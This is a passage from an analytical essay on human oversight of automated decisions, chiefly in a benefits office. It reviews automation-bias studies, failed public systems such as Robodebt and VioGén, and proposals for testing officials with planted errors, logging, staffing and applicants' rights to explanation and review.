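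Many people would accept that ratio for a benefit that pays the rent, because a refused family may lose its home. The two errors are closer in harm if the office later demands an overpayment back from people who have spent it, as happened to Dutch parents. A refused applicant at least knows about the decision and can object, whereas an overpayment can grow unnoticed for years. For a small heating supplement, overpayment may be the worse error. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two errors before anyone can judge whether the oversight works.

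The model also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both can change. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that people become less able to oversee a system when the system is good. If officials who rarely see errors stop looking for them, *d* falls along with *e*. And the model covers only the outputs that overseers see. If the benefits system wrongly approves someone, there is no proposed refusal for an official to review.

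### Doctors and planted errors

To measure *d*, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and the easiest way to know is to plant the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The first group had evidently missed errors they were able to notice.

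An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Average scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the group given correct advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice.

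This suggests that awareness of automation bias doesn't prevent it. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether these physicians would have done better on their own.

The errors in the two trials were planted, so a stronger model would not have changed them, and in that respect the results stay relevant as models improve. In ordinary use, however, a good system errs in far fewer than half of cases, so overseers have less reason to stay alert than in the trials.

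### Recruiters and bankers who ignored good advice

The most relevant experiment for hiring and lending found nearly the opposite problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

In the experiment, 528 members of the public first played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and in a separate game received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then saw twelve pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

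One group of professionals decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "generic" system whose inputs included gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "fair" system that did not use those inputs. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Bankers averaged 109.1 points without a system and 109.8 with the generic one. They would have earned 119.8 if they had always followed its recommendations. Recruiters also missed out on points by not always following the system.

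If someone overrides a system equally often whether it is right or wrong, *d* and *f* are equal and the threshold is 50%. Their checks then reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

The advice still influenced the choices. Professionals without a system tended to favour women and Germans. Those with the generic system, which preferred men and Germans, showed the same preferences as the system. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans. In the conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and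 asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

The measured gap between human and machine performance is probably larger than the real one, because the systems were trained on the same 528 people the professionals had to choose between. Choosing between two strangers is also not much like examining a benefits file. The finding on discrimination is harder to dismiss, because participants knew what the generic system did and followed it just as often.

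Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, although overseers probably have others. Training that only warned these professionals to trust the system less would have addressed the wrong problem. It might have given them a respectable reason to follow their own preferences.

### Earlier experiments

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers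 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that a clear explanation can make a wrong recommendation more harmful. They asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Recommendations from a machine-learning system did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations with short, easily readable explanations made those choices worse. More recent work with language models is more encouraging. In the radiology study *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians spot and correct the model's errors. A longer chain of reasoning gives a doctor more to check than a short list of factors.

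Not all doctors did badly with the older systems either. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without AI support. They followed the AI's advice more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, and they did better with the system than either they or the system did alone. They seem to have weighed their own confidence against the system's in each case. These specialists could see the evidence for themselves, as an official can when checking a payslip but not when checking a prediction of fraud.

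Catching errors takes effort as well as skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An office that requires a written reason for every override, but none for a confirmation, likewise makes overriding a decision more work than confirming it.

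The best evidence on public officials comes from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert, and found no such difference. The officials may still have checked the advice poorly, because people can defer too much to both experts and algorithms.

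Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, whose participants were not civil servants. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not generalize to an office that has never had a scandal, or to the same officials ten years later.

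### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so it helps to pool them. The largest pooled analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

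AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. The pattern still matches the team's earlier analysis, in which humans compiled 106 experiments, mostly on older, non-generative systems. Combinations of humans and AI also did better than humans alone in that analysis, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

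That earlier analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, also found an important pattern. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on both. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with these results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
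|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, can't tell when the system is wrong either. An official who knows the benefit rules thoroughly may therefore catch the system's errors when checking an income figure, but miss them when judging whether an applicant is likely to commit fraud.

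It is unclear how far these averages apply to a particular office, because results varied enormously between experiments and the tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to creative writing. Averages also hide differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges override algorithms at high rates, but it also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out relevant additional information.

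Most experiments also gave participants no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that did so had somewhat better results, particularly when they also provided explanations. The reanalysis concludes that the literature underestimates what people and AI can do together. That may be true, but a benefits official rarely learns whether a refusal was right unless the applicant appeals, so experiments without feedback may reflect the job quite well.

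Results from older systems can overstate or understate how well people oversee newer ones. A better system makes fewer errors, so overseers who improved on its predecessor's decisions may make its decisions worse, and the remaining errors may be subtler. But a modern system can show an official the passage in a payslip that it relied on, which few older systems could do.

### Three systems in daily use

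Records from working systems avoid the artificiality of experiments, but they seldom include the correct answer.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. It found that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors and regarded the software as objective. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules on what data could be used were not set out in a statute.

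Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, the software calculates a risk level, and the officer can raise it. The level influences how much protection the woman gets. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases. Some of that agreement is expected because the score is based on the officers' own answers.

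The New York Times reported in 2024 that a review of 98 killings of women assessed by VioGén had found 55 with a negligible or low risk score. A missed error can be fatal, but the review can't be used to estimate how often officers missed one, because it covered only women who were killed and left out the many others with low scores who were not attacked again.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded the following year, removed most of the human checks. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income from the tax office. Where the figures differed and the person gave no explanation the agency accepted, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars every two weeks for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half, averaging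 gives 1,000 dollars every two weeks all year. The person then appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars and to owe money.

Staff had previously investigated such differences. Under Robodebt, benefit recipients had to do this work, finding old payslips to disprove a debt. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

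People often cite Robodebt as a reason to have humans oversee automated decisions. Officials who checked payslips would certainly have stopped many false debts, but officials told to apply the averaging rule would have confirmed them, because the software had followed the rule correctly. The rule itself was wrong, and only the people in charge of the scheme could have changed it.

### What a rate of agreement can reveal

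Polish clerks agreed with their system more than 99% of the time and Spanish police 95% of the time. It is tempting to infer that both groups were rubber stamps. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American systems, uses the frequency with which reviewers reject a recommendation to judge whether oversight exists only in name. Yet two very different benefits offices can have the same figure:

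| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 400 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 100 | 20 |
| Errors after checks | 0 | 460 |
| Rate of agreement | 95% | 95% |

Office A's officials are perfect. Office B's officials do no better than if they picked files at random, and they leave more errors than they found. The recruiters and bankers showed that a low rate of agreement is no better evidence of careful work than a high one.

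Still, overseers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so the share of errors they catch (*d*) can be no higher than the share of outputs they override divided by the share that are wrong (*e*). If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 0.6% of them caught at most 12% of the errors. If 20% of VioGén's risk levels were wrong, officers caught at most a quarter of the errors. An office that rarely overrides its system therefore needs independent evidence that the system is rarely wrong.

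The harm that oversight prevents is also a better measure of its success than how often overseers intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an official who overrides three decisions a month could be more effective than one who overrides fifty, if each of the three would have cost a family its home.

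### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

The American researcher Ben Green uses such evidence to argue that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that they give a false sense of security and so allow public bodies to adopt systems that would be unacceptable without a human check. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

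Madeleine Clare Elish called this last effect a *moral crumple zone* in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. At the benefits office, the official whose name is in the log would take the blame.

Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of overseers' sense of responsibility, recommends designing oversight so that overseers can know what is happening and influence it. In the British exam grading of 2020, by contrast, an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it was applied, according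 to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

One reply to Green is that poor average performance does not mean oversight is impossible. The endoscopists knew when to disagree with their system, and a simple warning improved the scores of the physicians in the 2026 trial. Green can accept this, because he objects to policies that assume without evidence that people can oversee a system. The reply succeeds only for offices that have evidence that people can oversee their systems.

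Another reply is that if the law stopped requiring oversight, an agency under pressure to save money might keep its system and dismiss the officials who check it, much as Australia's agency cut much of its checking. Green hopes that agencies would instead have to justify their systems on other grounds, and that some would give them up. In the first row of the model's table, overseers who caught only 30% of the errors still spared 120 families a month. Ending oversight before a better safeguard exists would expose those families to errors for a gain that might never come.

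Oversight also serves purposes that error rates do not measure, such as individual justice and accountability. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, adds empathy to the list. Empathy is a reason to have officials who talk to applicants, but not officials who only confirm proposals.

The GDPR and the AI Act partly address the concern about shifting blame to individual officials, because they place their duties on organisations. This limits who can be fined, but managers can still discipline officials and newspapers can still name them.

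Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the system went into use. This moves the burden of proof from the applicant to the agency, which, unlike the applicant, can run tests. But institutions also ignore evidence. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt despite an earlier legal warning about income averaging. An outsider therefore needs to be able to read the agency's evidence and have the power to stop the system.

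## Conditions and tests for effective oversight

To prove its human checks work, as Ben Green demands, the benefits office must know what an official needs to stop a wrong refusal and how to measure whether the official stops it.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To be effective, an overseer must be able to reliably avert risks, which requires four conditions: some available action would avert the risk, and the overseer knows when to take that action, can carry it out and wants to.

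*Causal power* means the overseer can change the system's output or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores objections by default. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing a jobseeker's profile.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose a response. The Dutch officials who never learned why the model had selected a file lacked it. The same problem can arise when a company builds recruitment software on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that the software company may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer using the software may then struggle to oversee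 it.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS reports that the safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators also faulted Uber because its system did too little to detect and prevent such distraction. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, hiring a more conscientious person will not make the oversight reliable.

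*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to everyone's interests. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Intentions can also conflict when one person has two roles. An HR manager who must invite only the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct a system that unfairly ranks some people low.

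The AI Act contains little about intentions, although its oversight rules touch on the other three conditions. Employers can still influence an overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. It also acknowledges that design may not stop someone with bad intentions.

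Sterz and colleagues also require power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility. An official who lacked any one of these does not deserve blame for missing an error. People seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

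The four conditions help find faults in oversight, but they cannot establish that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the context. The only practical way to learn whether an official knows enough to spot wrong refusals is to check whether she spots them.

### Tracing a missed error

When an official misses an error, the office needs to know why. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into steps, each of which can fail: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly, she must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment.

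Suppose the system mistakes a one-off bonus for monthly salary and proposes a refusal, which an official confirms. The payslip may have been missing from her screen, or she may have skipped or misread it. She may have needed a manager's signature to override the proposal, or the letter may already have gone out. Training would help if she misread the payslip, but it would do nothing about a missing document or a letter sent too early.

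Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, an official corrects individual refusals. In the systemic layer, a team studies patterns over weeks and changes the software or the way people work. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the contract with the supplier. If nobody tells the systemic team about the bonus error, officials will keep correcting it one file at a time and will miss some.

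The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Its creators tried it on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials tested whether the template was practical, not whether overseers caught more errors.

### Practical measures and their costs

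**Protected review time** comes first because most other measures depend on it. The EDPS cites research on aviation suggesting that time pressure can worsen automation bias. No study can establish that twenty minutes is right for the benefits office, but the office can give officials test files at five, ten, twenty and forty minutes and see where the catch rate stops rising. The added staff time is easy to calculate and often large. For this office, each extra minute per file adds 33 hours a month.

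Deciding before seeing the output helps protect officials from anchoring, in which a number or answer they have already seen influences their later judgment. An official who has seen "refuse" tends to notice the facts that support refusal. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters this effect, although people then like the system less.

Hiding the proposal isn't enough at the benefits office, because officials receive only proposed refusals and so know the system's answer before they open the file. The office would also have to mix in proposed approvals. This takes more time, but it uncovers wrong approvals and gives officials practice in deciding alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

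**Training on known failures** has some experimental support. The EDPS and Sterz and colleagues both cite a 2008 study of process control, the work done in a plant's control room. Participants who had experienced the system's failures during training showed less automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice despite their 20 hours of training. Practice with the system's own mistakes is therefore probably more useful than a general course on AI. Training five officials for 20 hours each takes 100 hours, and the office must repeat part of the training when an update changes the kinds of error. The training should also include correct proposals, or officials may learn to distrust everything.

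A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, especially if neither sees the other's answer. If each independently catches 60% of wrong refusals, together they catch 84%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a file that misleads one official often misleads the other. If either reviewer can block a refusal, they also block more correct ones. Two people who each wrongly overturn 5% of correct refusals will together overturn almost 10%. Reviewing every refusal twice also doubles the hours, so it makes more sense to reserve double review for refusals that could lead to a family losing its home.

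**Sampling** takes less staff time than checking every case, but it doesn't protect people outside the sample. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 proposed refusals are wrong and officials examine a random 200. They will see about ten of the wrong ones, and about 90 other families will be wrongly refused. Sampling protects small groups least. If 40 applicants have foreign payslips and the system wrongly refuses ten of them, the sample has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. Officials could check all 40 files in about 13 hours. The EDPS recommends using representative samples, examining risky or uncertain cases more closely, and using the findings to correct the system. The office should keep part of its sample random, because officials cannot work out the system's overall error rate from suspicious files alone.

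Airports already use **planted test cases**. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this as a way to keep people attentive but gives no figures for its effect. The office could also use planted errors to measure what share its officials catch, as researchers did with physicians. It would need realistic files and a safeguard to stop test letters from reaching anyone.

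Outside audits can examine things that managers might prefer to overlook, such as whether officials have enough time or fear consequences for disagreeing with the system. An auditor who spends half an hour re-deciding each of 300 files needs 150 hours. That is expensive for a small town, but several offices with the same software could share the cost.

**Protecting staff who override** the system takes relatively little time. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let wrong outputs stand. The office should ask for a short reason for every decision, whether it confirms or overrides the proposal. At one minute per file, this takes 33 hours a month. The office should also promise not to punish a reasonable override that later proves mistaken. An official who overrides carelessly may need retraining, but managers should judge this from many files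 rather than one embarrassing payment.

### Institutionalised distrust

All these measures depend on people who have reasons to cut corners. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent, biased or self-interested. He takes the idea from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a democracy partly because its elections, courts and separate powers do not depend on everyone in office being good. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and derives six principles from it, which the EDPS summarises. The benefits office could apply them as follows:

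| Principle | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office publishes its reasons for using the system and its evidence that officials catch errors |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors serve for three years and then rotate |
| Collective decisions | A panel judges the test results, rather than one manager |
| Limited competence | The auditors may test and report, but may not also sell the office software |
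| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can go to court over failed oversight |
| Transparency | The office publishes test results and says whether software assists its overseers |

The principles can conflict. Auditors who rotate are less likely to become friendly with the office, but they leave just as they have learned how the benefit rules work. Members of a panel can also share a prejudice, and the EDPS notes that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Laux offers it as scaffolding for local solutions and does not claim that it guarantees safe systems. The main advantage of institutionalised distrust is that the office doesn't have to find unusually virtuous officials.

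### Staffing the benefits office

Reviewing 2,000 proposed refusals a month at twenty minutes each takes about 667 hours. If each official has 130 hours a month for files after leave, meetings and training, the office needs just over five reviewers. At three minutes per file, the work takes 100 hours and one official can do it, so a manager under pressure to save money has a reason to shorten reviews.

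In a stronger design, officials review every proposed refusal, and a second official independently reviews the 200 with the most serious consequences. The office mixes 100 proposed approvals with 100 of the refusals and hides the system's answer in all of them. It also plants 200 test files each quarter.

| Task | Hours per month |
|---|---|
| Review of 2,000 proposed refusals | 667 |
| Second review of 200 grave cases | 67 |
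| Review of 100 proposed approvals | 33 |
| Test files | 22 |
| Total | 789 |

The stronger design takes about six reviewers. If an hour of review costs 40 euros, this design costs 31,560 euros a month and the three-minute check costs 4,000. Suppose the stronger design catches 80 of the system's 100 monthly errors and the quick check catches 30. For an extra 27,560 euros, 50 more families would avoid a wrongful refusal, at about 550 euros per family. That figure leaves out the cost of preparing the test files and of wrongly overturned refusals, but it is well below one month of a 900-euro benefit.

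The system would still save work. If officials needed 45 minutes to decide each of the 2,000 files without it, they would spend 1,500 hours.

### Testing the officials

To learn whether its officials catch 80%, the office plants 100 files in which the proposed refusal is wrong. It can adapt them from old cases whose correct outcome is certain. Officials know that such files exist but not which ones they are.

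If officials catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 30%, but luck may have affected the result. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate lies roughly between 22% and 40%. If they caught six of only 20 planted errors, the range would be about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to be much use. If five officials share 100 planted errors, each sees about 20, which is enough to assess the office as a whole but too few to rank individuals fairly.

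The test also needs files in which the proposed refusal is correct. Otherwise an official could score 100% by overriding every proposal. The office therefore plants 200 files each quarter, half of them with correct proposals.

Spreading the files over three months makes the test more realistic. If the system makes 100 errors a month, adding 100 more in the same month would double the error rate, and officials who keep finding errors may look harder than usual.

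### Terms that an authority could enforce

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation could always argue afterwards that its approach had been the best possible one. The rule therefore has to fix the figures before the test. For the benefits office, it could read:

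1. Officials must catch at least 70% of planted wrong refusals and overturn no more than 5% of planted correct ones.
2. No official may review more than three proposed refusals an hour.
3. The office must log what each official saw and could do at the time of each decision.
4. If the office fails the test, it must stop using the system's proposals until it passes a new one.

The 70% minimum comes from a decision about how much harm to tolerate. If 100 proposals a month are wrong and the legislator will tolerate no more than 30 wrongful refusals, officials must catch 70. If an update raises the number of wrong proposals to 200, they must catch 170, or 85%, to stay within the same limit. The minimum should therefore rise when the system makes more wrong proposals, and the office should repeat the test after any update that changes the system's proposals.

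Chance makes a single cut-off unfair. An office whose officials catch 70% of errors on average would catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors almost half the time. A fairer rule would pass the office if it caught 80 or more, suspend the system if it caught 60 or fewer, and require a larger test for any result in between. The legislator must still specify what happens during the larger test, and the safest option is for officials to decide the most serious cases without the system.

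Suspending an automated system also harms applicants. At 45 minutes per file, six officials with 780 hours between them can decide 1,040 applications a month, which leaves 960 people waiting. The rule should require a fallback plan in advance, with borrowed staff and provisional payments for applicants in urgent need. Without one, the office will know that an authority may hesitate to order a suspension.

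### Logs as proof

One of the seven oversight checks listed by Buscemi and colleagues requires tamper-evident logs, which reveal whether anyone altered an entry later. But an unaltered entry can still omit the important facts. A typical entry might record only that an official confirmed a refusal at 10:42. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log of actions alone cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene, and that it must also record whether the person had the authority and enough time to do so at the moment of decision.

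For each refusal, the benefits office should therefore record:

- the documents and the proposal on the official's screen, and the order in which they appeared
- which documents the official opened, and for how long
- whether the official's account allowed an override without a manager's approval
- when the letter was due to go out
- the decision and the reason for it

Janssen presents these features as necessary for proof but does not claim that they are sufficient, since someone can still falsify a complete record. He has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings with richer records but has not yet reported results. The basic argument is persuasive even without those results, because nobody can tell from "confirmed at 10:42" whether the official had the power to refuse.

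The office needs such a record for every decision, because averages can hide neglected cases. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the British data protection regulator (ICO), describes a recruitment process in which a manager carefully weighs a successful candidate's answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance on automated decisions between March and May. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the draft says that a trained person should consider the relevant data and be able to change the outcome before the decision takes effect. The proposed log would show most of this, but the office would have to document the training separately.

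Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance. If managers use them to find the slowest official, they will create the time pressure that the cap is meant to prevent. The law should limit the use of logs to checking decisions and investigating errors.

### How an office could cheat

A manager who knows which week the test files arrive can tell everyone to be careful that week. Officials may also recognise planted files by odd names or missing correspondence. An outside body should therefore prepare the files and choose when they appear. It should also add new kinds of error, especially ones that real applicants have exposed on appeal, so that officials don't learn to spot only the errors used in earlier tests.

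The cap is easier to evade. An official can leave a file open for twenty minutes while doing something else, and the log will record twenty minutes of review. The log can show whether she opened the payslip, but not whether she read it. This is a reason to put most weight on the catch rate and treat time as supporting evidence.

The cost of testing is a more serious objection than cheating. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that good tests need people trained in empirical research, and that results from one workplace may not transfer to another. It suggests combining checklists with experiments, for example by testing only where a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but an office with excellent paperwork might never be tested. It would be better to test every office that refuses essential benefits and use checklists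 alone for systems that can do little harm.

A small office with 50 proposed refusals a month cannot hide 100 planted errors among them in a quarter. Offices that use the same software could pool their results if their officials work under similar conditions. If one office allows twenty minutes per case and another allows three, a shared average would conceal the failure of oversight at the second office.

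### Cases without a correct answer

A test file with a planted income error has a correct answer, but a question of hardship often doesn't. The office can ask ten experienced people, including outside benefits advisers, to decide the same hardship files independently. If nine agree on a file, it is clear enough to use in a test. If they split six to four, the office should not mark an official wrong for agreeing with the four.

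Paired files can test the unclear cases. The office sends two versions of a file to different officials, identical except for a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's nationality. If officials recognise hardship in 60 of 100 files with Dutch names and 45 of the same 100 with foreign names, something is probably wrong, even though nobody knows the right answer to any single file. This method cannot detect an office that is equally harsh to everyone. To detect that, a court or legislature has to say what the law means.

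A bank can't fully check its predictions about who will repay, because it never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly refuse and compare the results with its predictions. These loans should be small, because defaults cost the bank money and can leave borrowers in debt.

Some mistakes are clear even when there is no correct outcome. An official who assesses hardship without opening the applicant's letter about her illness has made such a mistake, whatever the decision.

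### When effective oversight is impossible

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should follow when meaningful oversight is out of reach. The answer should depend on which condition fails.

If officials can't understand the proposals, the office should try a simpler system, even a less accurate one. Suppose the complex system makes 100 wrong proposals a month and officials catch 30% of them, leaving 70. A table of rules that shows which condition an applicant failed makes 140 wrong proposals, but officials catch 80%, leaving 28. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer transparent models for high-stakes decisions. The advantage disappears if the simple system is much worse or its errors are just as hard to spot, so the office should test both systems.

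If officials understand the proposals but can't check enough of them, using the system more narrowly may solve the problem. The system could propose a refusal only when a recent payslip puts income well above the limit, and leave everything else to officials. Sterz and colleagues describe a more technical version in which a system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides when the set holds one answer, and a person chooses when it holds several. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. For benefits, the cases that the system decides alone would still need a legal basis under Article 22 GDPR and some human monitoring under the AI Act.

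Some systems should not be used at all. The EDPS says that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment, because a reviewer cannot repair a method that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. A benefits office should also stop using a system if officials keep failing the test after the office has given them more time, simplified the software and narrowed its use. The office would then have to decide applications by hand, which takes longer, so it should budget for this before buying the system.

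## Explanation and human review for the affected person

Even good officials miss some errors. If those at the benefits office catch 80 of the 100 wrong proposals each month, 20 applicants still receive a wrongful refusal. Correcting these refusals depends largely on the applicants, who often know facts that no official has seen.

### From notice to court

Suppose the benefit has an income limit of 1,800 euros a month. An applicant earns 1,700 euros, but her March payslip includes a one-off bonus of 600 euros. The system takes 2,300 euros to be her regular monthly income and proposes a refusal, which an official confirms. To get her benefit, she may have to go through five steps:

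1. She learns that the office used a system.
2. She receives an explanation of how her data led to the refusal.
3. A person re-examines the decision.
4. She contests the outcome and gets an answer to her argument.
5. A court rules on the refusal.

If she doesn't know that software read her payslip, she has no reason to ask how. Without an explanation, she can still request a review, but she won't know that the bonus caused the refusal, so she can't point it out to the reviewer, who may then misread the payslip too. To contest the outcome, she needs a person with the power to accept her argument, because software that misread the payslip once would probably do so again. A judge needs the office's reasons and its answer to her objection in order to check them, and many countries require people to object to the office before they can sue.

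### Where the rights come from

| Source | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | At least for Article 22 decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved, on request |
| Article 22(3) GDPR | Article 22 decisions that rely on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and to contest the decision |
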